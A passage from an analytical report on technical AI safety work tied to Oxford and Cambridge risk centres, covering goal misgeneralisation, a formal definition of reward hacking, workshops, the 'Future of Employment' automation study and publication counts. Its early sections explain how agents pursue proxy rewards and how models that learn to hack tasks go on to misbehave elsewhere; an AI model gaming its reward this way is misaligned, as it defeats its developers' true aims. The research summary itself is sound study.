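*p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

*p*<sub>agt</sub> is the probability of the path if it comes from an agent pursuing some goal *R*. *p*<sub>dev</sub> is its probability if it comes from a "device", a fixed rule *d* that links each observation to an action. In both, η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment but *p*<sub>agt</sub> is on average larger than *p*<sub>dev</sub>.

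They calculated both quantities for paths on a grid of 20 by 20 squares:

| Behaviour | Probability that an agent produced it |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 99.99% |
| Takes the shortest path to the place where the goal used to be | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 6.7% |

The formula classifies these cases correctly, but the researchers had scripted the paths to be clear examples of each type. The calculation is intractable for a video game, so they based their conclusion about CoinRun on watching what the agent did.

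Langosco and colleagues also found a mismatch between the two components of that agent's training method, a "critic" that estimates future reward and an "actor" that learns to choose moves the critic rates highly. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor went straight through in all 114 cases. Even a correct critic might therefore not have been enough to produce an actor with the right goal.

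Nothing in the agent's training distinguished "reach the coin" from "reach the end", so it arguably made no mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann had found a similar ambiguity in human behaviour. Langosco and colleagues accept that the outcome then depends on which goal the algorithm tends to learn. When they placed the coin at a random position in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent pursued it far more often.

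But ambiguity is only part of the explanation. In the maze, the researchers also let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, so heading for the corner didn't always work. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Varied training is a good remedy if the designers know what to vary, as they did here because they had created the confusion themselves.

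### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

A proxy is a reward function that stands in for the true one, as the parcel robot's did. *Reward hacking* occurs when pursuing the proxy leads to bad results as judged by the true one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described it with the example of a cleaning robot that makes messes to earn rewards for clearing them up. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, including Krueger, gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022).

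Let *J*₁(π) be the total reward to expect from policy π by the true reward function, and *J*₂(π) the total by the proxy. The two reward functions are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π improves the proxy score but serves the true aim less well. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

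Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner cares equally about all three, but the proxy gives a point only for the attic. Suppose the robot has just three policies, A, B and C:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 |
| B: clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 2 | 0 |
| C: clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
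| Mixture: A with probability ¼, otherwise C | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With only A, B and C, the proxy is unhackable. It doesn't distinguish B from C, but it never reverses the owner's preference. If the robot can also choose at random between A and C, as in the last row, the proxy ranks this mixture above B, although the owner would much prefer B. The same pair of reward functions is now hackable because the robot has more policies to choose from.

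The main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains a small neighbourhood, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from its own. Over such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward function does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies contains such a neighbourhood, so the only useful proxy that is unhackable over all policies is one equivalent to the true reward function.

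The proof depends on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

*J*(π) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) *F*<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*),

where *F*<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*) counts how often π takes action *a* in situation *s*, with later visits counting for less. Picture each policy as a point on a map, with these counts as its coordinates. A reward function is then a flat slope over the map, with straight, parallel contour lines. If the contours of two slopes cross at some point, a step in the right direction from there leads up one slope and down the other. Inside a neighbourhood there is a policy in every direction, so one of them makes the pair hackable. The only escape is for the two slopes to have the same contours and rise the same way, and then they rank all policies identically.

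Skalse and colleagues hoped to avoid this result by considering only policies with nearly the best score, or only those that almost always take the same action in a given situation. Neither restriction helps, because both sets still contain neighbourhoods. But for any finite set of policies with different visit counts, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward function, though it may be hard to find. If the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, a proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable. If the owner values the kitchen at 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, though the owner prefers the kitchen.

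The definition is very strict. It counts a trivial disagreement between proxy and true reward as much as a disastrous one, and it includes policies that training would almost never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. Solving climate change would score higher on the true reward but badly on the proxy, though the agent is very unlikely to discover this. They suggest that later definitions ignore small losses or weight policies by how likely training is to reach them.

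They nevertheless concluded that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The first half is well supported, but the second goes beyond the theorem, which proves that a harmful improvement in the score exists but does not establish whether training will find it. They acknowledged that, with some care, developers had so far usually avoided reward hacking. In an earlier experimental study that they cite, optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

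### Later work and language models

Researchers have since built on the definition while avoiding its strictness. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical but applies it to only two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy for a corrected proxy. The corrected proxy is provably unhackable over that pair. This guarantee is much weaker than safety over all policies, but it is consistent with the theorem, which implies that safety has to come from limiting the choice of policies.

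*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes faulty reward signals from faulty environments, where the scoring is reasonable but an agent finds a bug that lets it bypass the task. Skalse and colleagues' definition covers both because it compares only policies' scores. Developers still need the distinction to know whether to rewrite the reward or repair the environment.

The most direct advance on goal misgeneralisation is *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), listed among Krueger's papers in the bibliography *David Krueger*. The paper examines the usual practice of training for the highest average reward. Suppose the coin is at the end in 99 levels out of 100. An agent that always runs to the end, and misses the coin in the other level, averages 9.9 points, while one that seeks the coin averages 10, so slightly imperfect training may never distinguish between them.

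The alternative minimises worst-case *regret*, the largest gap on any level between an agent's score and the best possible one. This gap is 10 points for the runner and zero for the coin-seeker. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that comes close to the best average score, but not training that comes close to the smallest worst-case regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, although they did not always find the policy with the least regret. Others have tried using feedback from a language model, in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024).

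*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a conjecture about why InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers to questions its developers had not meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. It may have learned to be helpful in general from examples in which helpfulness was always right. But if its reward function also scored such answers highly, the reward function was at fault. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how training would have scored answers that it may never have covered. The paper also warns that a better understanding of the world could make the problem worse, since a model with the wrong goal would then pursue it more effectively.

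In 2025 Evans, who by then ran a research group in Berkeley, and his colleagues connected the two problems in *School of Reward Hacks*. They reported that language models which had learned to hack harmless tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. Skalse and colleagues had considered only the harm done by optimising a bad proxy, while Langosco and colleagues had considered only what agents learn from a good one. If a bad proxy also changes how a model behaves elsewhere, checking that its hacks are harmless does not show that the model is safe.

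### What CSER contributed

CSER did not bring either group of authors together. Langosco and colleagues met through the AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try safety research. The camp and Open Philanthropy funded the work. Krueger joined only after their first preprint in 2021. He proposed the comparison of agents with devices and the experiment with the growing cheese region, and he did much of the rewriting. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, Armstrong's co-author on interruptible agents, ran the calculations on the grid.

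Joar Skalse at Oxford wrote the paper on reward hacking with Krueger and Krasheninnikov at Cambridge and Nikolaus Howe at Krueger's old institute in Montreal. They did not explain how they met, but they already had interests and colleagues in common. Skalse had co-written a 2019 paper on learned goals that Langosco and colleagues credit as perhaps the first to distinguish failures of goals from failures of skill, and Krasheninnikov had commented on drafts of the CoinRun paper. None of the four listed FHI or CSER as an affiliation, and these personal links probably explain the collaboration better than any tie between the centres.

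There is also no evidence that CSER paid for the laboratory or attracted Krueger to Cambridge. Tallinn funded the laboratory separately from his grant to CSER. When Gleave argued that Cambridge was a good place for a safety laboratory, he cited its strength in Bayesian machine learning, mathematics and computer science, but did not mention CSER.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* is the clearest product of the connection and the only paper listed on CSER's *David Krueger* page. Its 22 authors include Burden from CSER; Krueger, Langosco and Krasheninnikov from the laboratory; and Bhatt and Weller, who are associated with CFI. Judging by its title, the paper is an argument about social harms, not a technical output as defined earlier. CSER thus gave Krueger's group an affiliation and some nearby colleagues, but it had no visible part in the group's two main technical results.

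Krueger kept his CSER affiliation after leaving his job in Cambridge, and Mila, the Montreal institute where he now works, still lists it. In October 2025 Fazl Barez, another CSER affiliate, taught a five-day course on AI safety at Oxford, with Krueger as a guest tutor. According to *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025), doctoral students spent the first afternoon reproducing specification gaming (also called reward hacking) and goal misgeneralisation in grid worlds.

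## Workshops and conferences

The centres also held meetings that lasted a few days, whereas a laboratory or a doctorate involves years of collaboration. The meetings cost far less and let the centres invite researchers who did not want to move. Several concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Meeting | Hosts | Attendance | Technical researchers | Written result |
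|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter Intelligence, January 2011 | FHI | About 85 | 16 of the 35 who answered a poll | Report on the poll |
| AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts, December 2012 | FHI, with the AGI community | 111 or about 150 | Most, but hardly any from Oxford or Cambridge | Conference proceedings and nine journal papers |
| Machines and Employment, by 2013 | Oxford's engineers and an FHI programme | Unknown | A group from machine learning | *The Future of Employment* |
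| Philosophy and Theory of AI, September 2013 | FHI | 104 registered | A minority | A book |
| The Control Problem in AI, May 2016 | FHI | Ten visitors, plus FHI staff | Mostly from outside the university | None known |
| Bad Actors and AI, February 2017 | FHI, CSER and CFI | Over 30 | Unknown | A policy report |

### Oxford's AI conferences, 2011 to 2013

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* describes a long weekend of discussion among philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers. According to Sandberg, it was FHI's first conference explicitly about AI. Attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Demis Hassabis spoke for the newly founded DeepMind, which later partnered with FHI. Machine learning was on the programme mostly as background. According to a conference report quoted under the post *Videos from FHI's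 Winter Intelligence Conference*, Matthew Blaschko and Ben Kuipers described the state of the art in machine perception and learning.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an informal poll of the participants. Of the 35 respondents, eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The median estimate gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2050. Views did not differ significantly between fields, but a sample this small could have revealed only a large difference.

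In December 2012 FHI hosted two linked meetings at St Anne's College. AGI-12 was the fifth annual conference of researchers who wanted to build general AI, and AGI-Impacts, which followed it, dealt with the risks. *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller 2014) puts attendance at the main meeting at about 150, while *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) gives 111 for both meetings together. The lower figure is probably more reliable, because Müller and Bostrom used it to calculate the response rate for a questionnaire.

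Müller and Bostrom say the vast majority of these participants did technical work, but very few of the speakers came from the departments near FHI. PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* (2012) lists 38 contributed papers. Only one had an Oxford affiliation, a paper by Daniel Dewey of FHI presenting a theorem about decisions in causal models, and none had a Cambridge affiliation. Three other contributors later worked with the centres: Laurent Orseau, then in France and Switzerland, Marcus Hutter in Australia and José Hernández-Orallo in Valencia. The meeting may have helped to start those collaborations, though appearing on the same programme is weak evidence that it did.

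AGI-Impacts received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after anonymous review. Nine papers, including one by a keynote speaker, appeared in a special issue of a journal. In one of them, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions about AI and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones. Most of the others argued about ethics or outlined designs. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov, who worked in Russia, wrote one of the more mathematical papers, on an idealised learning agent called AIXI. Müller, who edited the issue, worried that work on machines nobody had yet built could end up looking more like theology than science.

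In the questionnaire, participants in the two Oxford meetings gave an average probability of 24 per cent that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly for humanity, up to an existential catastrophe, compared with 8 per cent among the hundred most cited AI authors. Only 29 of those hundred replied, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but FHI was evidently attracting people who already took its concerns seriously.

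The Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, in September 2013, leaned further towards philosophy. The keynote speakers included Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan, both later affiliated with CFI, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. PT-AI's *Programme* (2013) lists 34 contributed talks, none with "learning" in its title. Of the 104 people in PT-AI's *Registered Participants* (2013), 15 gave the University of Oxford or one of its colleges as their affiliation, and at least six of those belonged to FHI. Neither Michael Wooldridge nor Maike Osborne, two of the Oxford scientists most open to such subjects, is on the list. The conference led to a 2016 book, in which Müller and Bostrom published the results of their questionnaire.

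### How a workshop became an estimate for 702 occupations

Osborne had already taken part in a more productive meeting, the workshop on machines and employment. Its hosts were Oxford's Department of Engineering Science and the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. The programme belonged to FHI, according to PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* (2012), so the workshop was a joint event between a centre and a department.

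*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated which American jobs computers could take over. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, was at the Oxford Martin School and Osborne was in Engineering Science. They thanked six people from FHI for suggestions, including Bostrom, Armstrong and Dewey.

Frey and Osborne took their data from O\*NET, a US government database that describes the skills and tasks of each occupation. With a group of machine learning researchers, they hand-labelled only the 70 occupations about which they were most confident, because judging all 702 usable occupations would have been slow and it was unclear whether many of them could be automated. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought that computer-controlled equipment of the day, given enough data, could perform all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. They drew on the workshop's discussions of what machines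 could do.

They then needed a rule for the rest. The workshop and the technical literature had suggested three obstacles to automation, which Frey and Osborne measured with nine O\*NET variables:

- *perception and manipulation*: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces;
- *creative intelligence*: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts;
- *social intelligence*: perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

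For manual dexterity, the low end of the scale is screwing in a light bulb and the high end is open-heart surgery.

A classifier learned how these nine numbers related to the labels. It gives each occupation a score *f*(*x*), where *x* is the list of nine numbers, and turns the score into a probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*f*(*x*)</sup>).

A score of 0 means 50 per cent, a score of 2 means 88 per cent and a score of −2 means 12 per cent. The simplest choice for *f* is a weighted sum of the nine numbers, but then more originality, say, must always push the probability in the same direction by the same rule. Frey and Osborne preferred a Gaussian process, which assumes only that similar occupations tend to have similar scores. In the version they chose, the assumed correlation between the scores of occupations *x* and *x*′ has the form

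e<sup>−|*x* − *x*′|² / 2ℓ²</sup>,

where |*x* − *x*′| is the distance between the two lists and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. If ℓ is 20, occupations 10 points apart have a correlation of 0.88, and occupations 60 points apart have one of 0.01. A label for one kitchen job would therefore tell the program a lot about other kitchen jobs and almost nothing about surgeons. For an occupation unlike any of the labelled ones, the probability stays near 50 per cent.

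Frey and Osborne tested the classifier a hundred times, each time training it on a random half of the 70 labelled occupations and checking it on the other half. Given one occupation the researchers had labelled automatable and one they had not, it ranked the pair correctly about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the weighted sum. This is good evidence that the researchers had labelled consistently, but it cannot show that they were right about what machines would be able to do. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody could know whether an occupation was automatable until somebody had automated it. They treated their own labels as possibly wrong and used the trained classifier to revise them and to assess the other 632 occupations.

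### What the 47 per cent means

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of computerisation was above 0.7 and low-risk if it was below 0.3. In 2010, high-risk occupations accounted for 47 per cent of US employment, or about 65 million jobs, medium-risk ones for 19 per cent and low-risk ones for 33 per cent. Most workers in transport, office support and manufacturing were in the high-risk group. Better-paid and better-educated workers tended to be at lower risk.

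Sandberg calls the 47 per cent figure widely misunderstood. It is the share of workers in occupations rated as high risk, not a forecast of how many would lose their jobs or an average of the probabilities. Frey and Osborne estimated what would be technically possible over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", and did not try to forecast how many new jobs would appear or how many employers would find automation worth the cost. If two occupations have a million workers each and probabilities of 0.72 and 0.68, the method counts only the first million as high risk, although the two occupations are almost equally exposed.

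The main criticism is of the use of whole occupations, which *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) argues could overestimate how many jobs are automatable, because machines replace tasks. Suppose 1,000 people work as bookkeepers, and 300 of them spend most of their time advising clients. A classifier given only the occupation assigns all 1,000 the same probability, but one given each person's tasks could put those 300 at lower risk. IFOW's *Automation and the future of work* cites two much lower estimates, 9 per cent from researchers in Mannheim and 14 per cent from a later study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD study found that another 32 per cent of jobs had a 50 to 70 per cent risk.

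Frey and Osborne partly anticipated the objection by labelling an occupation automatable only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks. But they relied on one standard description per occupation, which may fit many of its workers badly. Frey told the New Statesman that the OECD had used the Oxford training data and then allowed for variation within occupations, but had not published enough evidence that this variation explained its lower figure. It is fair to ask for that evidence, but his reply also helps the critics. If both teams started from the same labels, the gap between 14 and 47 per cent must come from later choices in the analysis, so the headline number is sensitive to decisions that most of its readers never heard about.

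The forecast also depends on how long the three obstacles last. In a later reappraisal, described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, Frey and Osborne expected the obstacles to keep limiting automation unless there were major breakthroughs. Some of the 2013 evidence is already out of date, such as the failure of chat programs to pass for human in written conversation, which language models now do easily.

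### The control problem and misuse

FHI's later meetings were smaller. In May 2016 ten members of the California-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent a week in Oxford on the control problem. Soon afterwards the two organisations held a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley. More than fifty people from 25 institutions attended, though only about fifteen were there on a typical day. FHI named no paper from the Oxford week in its review of the year.

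That June, Jan Leike and two of the Californian researchers, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, showed that the two institutes could do technical work together by presenting a solution to the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. The problem is that agents learning to predict one another must start with a set of hypotheses that includes what the others will actually do, which is hard to arrange when the others are also predicting them. The paper must have been largely finished before the visitors arrived in May, so the week probably brought existing collaborators together rather than starting the collaboration.

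The 2017 workshop on the misuse of AI had the widest backing of any of these meetings. FHI hosted it in February with CSER and CFI, as part of the joint Strategic AI Research Centre. Miles Brundage, FHI's policy research fellow, co-chaired it. Confirmed participants came from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and Yale's Information Society Project. FHI wrote that the experts came from diverse disciplines to identify problems and possible solutions. The policy report it promised, on the malicious use of AI, appeared in 2018.

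### Why some meetings led to technical work

The employment workshop and the misuse workshop both applied machine learning expertise to a question about society, but the experts had different tasks. The organisers of the misuse workshop wanted a broad survey of dangers and remedies, which suited a jointly written policy report. Frey and Osborne wanted yes-or-no answers about particular occupations to use as data. Osborne could also do the analysis. In Oxford's submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of university research, the engineers stressed that the study relied on his expertise in machine learning.

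Even so, *The Future of Employment* is not a technical output as defined earlier, because its classifier came from an existing software package and its main contribution is a finding about jobs. The large conferences attracted technical papers, including Dewey's, through a call for submissions, but the contributors had done the work before they came. None of these meetings is known to have led to a new algorithm, theorem or experiment by a centre and a neighbouring department.

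The monthly seminars between FHI and DeepMind, whose researchers were already writing papers together, were the meetings most closely associated with new technical work. This may be due more to the people than to the format, since researchers with a shared project have a reason to keep meeting. Still, a centre that wanted joint papers would probably have done better to spend its money on a monthly seminar with nearby computer scientists than on another international conference.

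## How much technical work the ties produced

The known collaborations between 2005 and 2023 produced one confirmed joint paper, the 2019 lava study by FHI and Yarin Gal's group. A more generous count that includes work by students with links to the centres reaches 13.

### The count

The strict count includes joint papers, as defined earlier, whose authors listed both affiliations. The loose count adds technical papers by departmental researchers whom a centre funded, employed or hosted. Each piece of work counts once, so a workshop version and a later conference version count as one paper.

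The loose count required some judgement. It treats Schulze as a guest of FHI, although Dyson funded him, because he wrote his paper with Evans and Sandberg's history of the institute has a photograph of the two debugging together. It also includes four theoretical papers by Michael Cohen, whom Sandberg counts as FHI staff. One proves that an agent guaranteed to find the best strategy will eventually fall into any trap in its environment, because it has to try everything.

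| Year | Centre | Department | Subject | Link to the centre | Centre's name printed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | FHI | Oxford, unconfirmed | Agents that pay to see rewards | Evans | No |
| 2019 | FHI | Oxford Computer Science | Avoiding lava | Evans | Yes |
| 2020 | FHI | Oxford Computer Science | Comparing COVID-19 models | Brauner's scholarship | Unconfirmed |
| 2020 | FHI | Oxford Engineering Science | Pessimistic agents | FHI money | Unconfirmed |
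| 2020 | FHI | Oxford Engineering Science | Dangers of exploration | Cohen | Unconfirmed |
| 2020 | CFI | Cambridge Engineering | Explaining uncertainty | CFI money | No |
| 2020 | CFI | Cambridge Engineering | Hiding a model's unfairness | Bhatt and Weller | Unconfirmed |
| 2021 | FHI | Oxford Engineering Science | Unambitious agents | Cohen | Unconfirmed |
| 2021 | FHI | Oxford Engineering Science | Imitating a demonstrator | Cohen | Unconfirmed |
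| 2021 | CFI | Oxford Statistics | Agents' incentives | CFI money | No |
| 2022 | FHI | Oxford Computer Science | Choosing training data | Brauner's scholarship | No |
| 2022 | CFI | Cambridge Engineering | Short lists of answers | Bhatt's fellowship | Unconfirmed |
| 2023 | FHI | Oxford Computer Science | Detecting lies | Brauner's scholarship | Unconfirmed |

FHI accounts for nine of the 13 papers, CFI for four and CSER for none. Nothing in the table dates from before 2018, when FHI was already 13 years old.

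The strict count is between one and nine joint papers, because the printed affiliations on eight papers are unconfirmed. Four of those eight are Cohen's, and they would count only because one person belonged to both FHI and Engineering Science. If a joint paper must have different people from each side, the maximum is five.

The loose total also depends on the counting rules. David Krueger was a CSER affiliate, and counting affiliation as hosting would add the papers on goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking. A confirmed link between FHI and Lewis Hammond or James Fox would add their work on causal games, and the two follow-ups to CLUE might qualify if CFI paid for them. All five papers would bring the total to 18. Dropping the requirement that a paper be technical would add better-known work, including the *Science* paper on COVID-19 and the interviews about explanations.

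Both totals could be too low, because they come from known collaborations, not from a search of everything the departments published. Publication lists are of limited help with such a search. For example, OATML's *Yarin Gal* lists each of Gal's Oxford papers with its authors' names but not their affiliations at the time.

A count of papers also leaves out conversations. Other photographs in Sandberg's history show Tom Everitt working on AI safety with Jan Leike and Stuart Armstrong in 2016, and Joar Skalse in a discussion at FHI in January 2018. Everitt later led the paper on agents' incentives, and Skalse led the one on reward hacking. These visits may have influenced both papers, but the photographs can't show how much.

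### FHI's own publications

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists 26 technical reports. Only one is plainly about machine learning, a 2018 report on predicting what people would conclude after long thought. Two reports by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, arguably count as well. One is about safe access to very capable problem-solvers, and the other is about a language for intelligent machines. Most of the rest concern subjects such as catastrophic risk, moral uncertainty and space settlement.

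The series understates FHI's technical work, because the institute used it for papers that were too brief, too technical or too unusual for a journal. FHI's machine learning researchers, like others in their field, published mainly at conferences. The archive also has 13 papers from FHI's old website, at least three of them about how artificial agents learn or choose. One is Ryan Carey's 2019 test of quantilizers, which Cohen and colleagues later discussed.

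None of the people who wrote the 2018 report is known to have belonged to an Oxford science department at the time, but two soon joined one. Zachary Kenton moved to Gal's group and co-wrote the lava study, and Carey began his doctorate in Statistics. FHI's technical staff and interns therefore supplied the departments with recruits, which a count of joint papers mostly leaves out.

Sandberg's summary of FHI's research on controlling AI systems and teaching them human values cites seven works by FHI researchers, from a 2010 report to two 2017 papers on human oversight. The known co-authors from outside FHI were at DeepMind, Stanford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and none of the works is known to be a joint paper with an Oxford department. FHI's best-known technical results came from other partnerships.

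### How outsiders judged the output

The broadest comparison is Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), which collects research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, mainly to help donors compare organisations. Riedel and Deibel tried to include nearly all papers, books and reports from 17 organisations, including FHI, CSER and CFI, for 2016 to 2020, and found about 360. They linked a work to an organisation if an author listed it as an affiliation or acknowledged its funding. They split credit equally among the linked organisations, so a paper by FHI and DeepMind counted as half a work for each.

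Riedel and Deibel named four organisations as the largest contributors to technical safety: FHI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). FHI was therefore one of the most productive technical safety groups in the world, though it wrote very few papers with nearby departments. They also charted how often the 17 organisations collaborated. University departments were not among the 17, so the chart leaves out the collaborations this report covers.

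Their criteria were stricter than those of the loose count in one respect, because they excluded any paper that its authors would probably have written without any concern about transformative AI. That test would probably exclude the COVID-19 comparison, the method for choosing training data and the three Cambridge papers, leaving eight of the 13.

The 17 organisations produced 73 technical safety papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020. Three papers in the loose count from those years would probably meet Riedel and Deibel's criteria: the lava study and two of Cohen's. That is about 2 per cent of the 123. The 2020 figure is doubtful, because Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall and suspected they had missed recent papers. The totals including work from other organisations were 92 and 82, a much smaller drop.

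The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt criticised the method in comments under the post. He pointed to two papers from the same year with the same first author. The database included the one with DeepMind co-authors and left out the other, which had four times as many citations. Riedel replied that the bias was towards organisations focused on safety rather than large ones, and that he and Deibel had no efficient way to track everyone else. This bias would have hidden safety work by Oxford or Cambridge students who did not mention a centre, making the departments look less active than they were.

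Open Philanthropy (2017), FHI's main donor, praised the institute's strategic thinking when explaining a grant of about £1.6 million, but judged its proficiency in machine learning "somewhat limited". It worried that this might damage FHI's credibility or lead the institute to miss important points, and it thought junior researchers had too little guidance from senior ones. It was more hopeful about recent recruits with a machine learning background, and it valued the partnership with DeepMind.

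These judgements are compatible with Riedel and Deibel's, because a group can be one of the largest contributors to a very small field and still have few specialists. Open Philanthropy was also writing in early 2017, before the lava study, TruthfulQA and most of Evans's internships. One of its six questions for a later review was how FHI's collaborations with industrial AI laboratories were going, but none was about university departments.

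The size of FHI's 2018 award, up to £13.4 million by later figures, is a poor measure of technical work. According to Open Philanthropy, the largest parts were for a training programme, biosecurity and AI governance. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totalling about $20.4 million. The grant for new doctoral positions, which could be in any subject, was less than 5 per cent of that total.

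### Berkeley as a yardstick

CHAI is a useful comparison because it was also a university centre concerned with advanced AI, and it opened in 2016, the same year as CFI. Its founder, Stuart Russell, is a computer scientist. In 2019 its researchers published at least five technical papers on safety, including work on learning people's biases, training agents to cooperate with people, and inferring what people want from how they have already arranged their surroundings. The loose count has one paper for all three British centres that year.

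CHAI spent about $2 million in 2019, nearly all of it on a single subject. FHI was spending about £1 million a year in 2017 on subjects ranging from population ethics to pandemics. If a third of that went to technical AI research, as the posts in its joint centre with CSER suggest, FHI spent about $410,000 a year on it, a fifth of CHAI's budget. At the same spending per paper, CHAI's five papers would correspond to one a year from FHI.

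FHI exceeded this by the loose count, with nine papers from 2018 to 2023, but fell far short by the strict count unless most of the unconfirmed papers qualify. The calculation is very rough because FHI's budget grew after 2017, the figure of five for CHAI is a minimum, and departments, research councils and companies paid for much of the work in the loose count. It still suggests that FHI's technical budget was too small to support anything like CHAI's output, whoever its partners were.

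The comparison is also uneven because a CHAI paper can involve a computer scientist without an outside partner. Comparing all of FHI's technical papers with all of CHAI's would be a fairer test of productivity, and Riedel and Deibel put both centres in the top four on that measure. CHAI's advantage is much clearer in work that also belonged to a computer science department.

CSER spent about £800,000 a year in 2018 and 2019, also across many subjects, so it is not surprising that it had no joint papers before John Burden arrived.

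### Influence

Counting papers gives one that nobody reads the same weight as one that changes a field. Riedel and Deibel warned that citations, the obvious alternative, measure how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance. Papers about everyday uses of machine learning have a larger audience than papers about future AI, so they can easily collect more citations. Older papers have also had longer to collect them.

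Evidence of later use is more informative than the count, and much of it is for work not counted, such as TruthfulQA, the definition of reward hacking and semantic entropy.

Later researchers have also used some papers in the loose count, such as the one on choosing training data. The paper on agents' incentives belongs to a line of research that continues at Google DeepMind. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the company's causal alignment researchers have proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world. Everitt was already at DeepMind when he and Carey began working together, so DeepMind has at least as strong a claim to this research as either FHI or CFI.

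The lava study, the only confirmed joint paper, has no comparable record of later use. Counting only joint papers therefore understates the influence of people connected with the centres, but it leaves out no major joint result by a centre and a neighbouring department.

### Where the people went

Sebastian Farquhar has the best-documented later career of the doctoral students. In July 2026 he and Rohin Shah wrote the summary of recent work for Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the company's main group for technical work on existential risk. The team monitors the company's AI agents for signs of misbehaviour, studies how training affects a model's safety, and helps assess severe risks from Google's models. It has also advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years. One researcher in such a post could easily have more effect on safety than all the papers in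 the table.

Cohen and Evans moved to Berkeley, Bhatt joined the faculty at Cambridge, and Leike went on from DeepMind to OpenAI.

Current jobs are unconfirmed for most of the others, including Brauner, Mindermann, Lyle and the interns who worked on *Trial without Error*. People at prominent companies are also the easiest to trace, so these examples can't show what share of the students and interns stayed in AI safety.

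Some of the connections have outlasted FHI. Gal recently co-wrote a paper on the limits of making AI models forget dangerous knowledge with 18 others, including Mindermann and three CSER affiliates, Krueger, Barez and Hernández-Orallo. Gal also moved closer to the centres' concerns as a research director of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, where he founded a team on safeguards. He now advises the government's AI Security Institute.

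In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) took credit for inspiring "a vibrant ecosystem of organizations" and noted that leading AI laboratories and government agencies now work on its topics. Sandberg is more cautious, acknowledging that his account may look like claiming credit and that many of FHI's associates did most of the work of building these fields.

A centre deserves credit for a career to the extent that it changed what the person went on to do. Suppose a student has a 60 per cent chance of going into AI safety without FHI and an 80 per cent chance after working there. FHI then adds, on average, a fifth of a career per student, or two careers for every ten students. If FHI mostly chose people who had a 95 per cent chance of entering the field anyway, it would add at most half a career for every ten of them, even if all ten ended up at leading laboratories.

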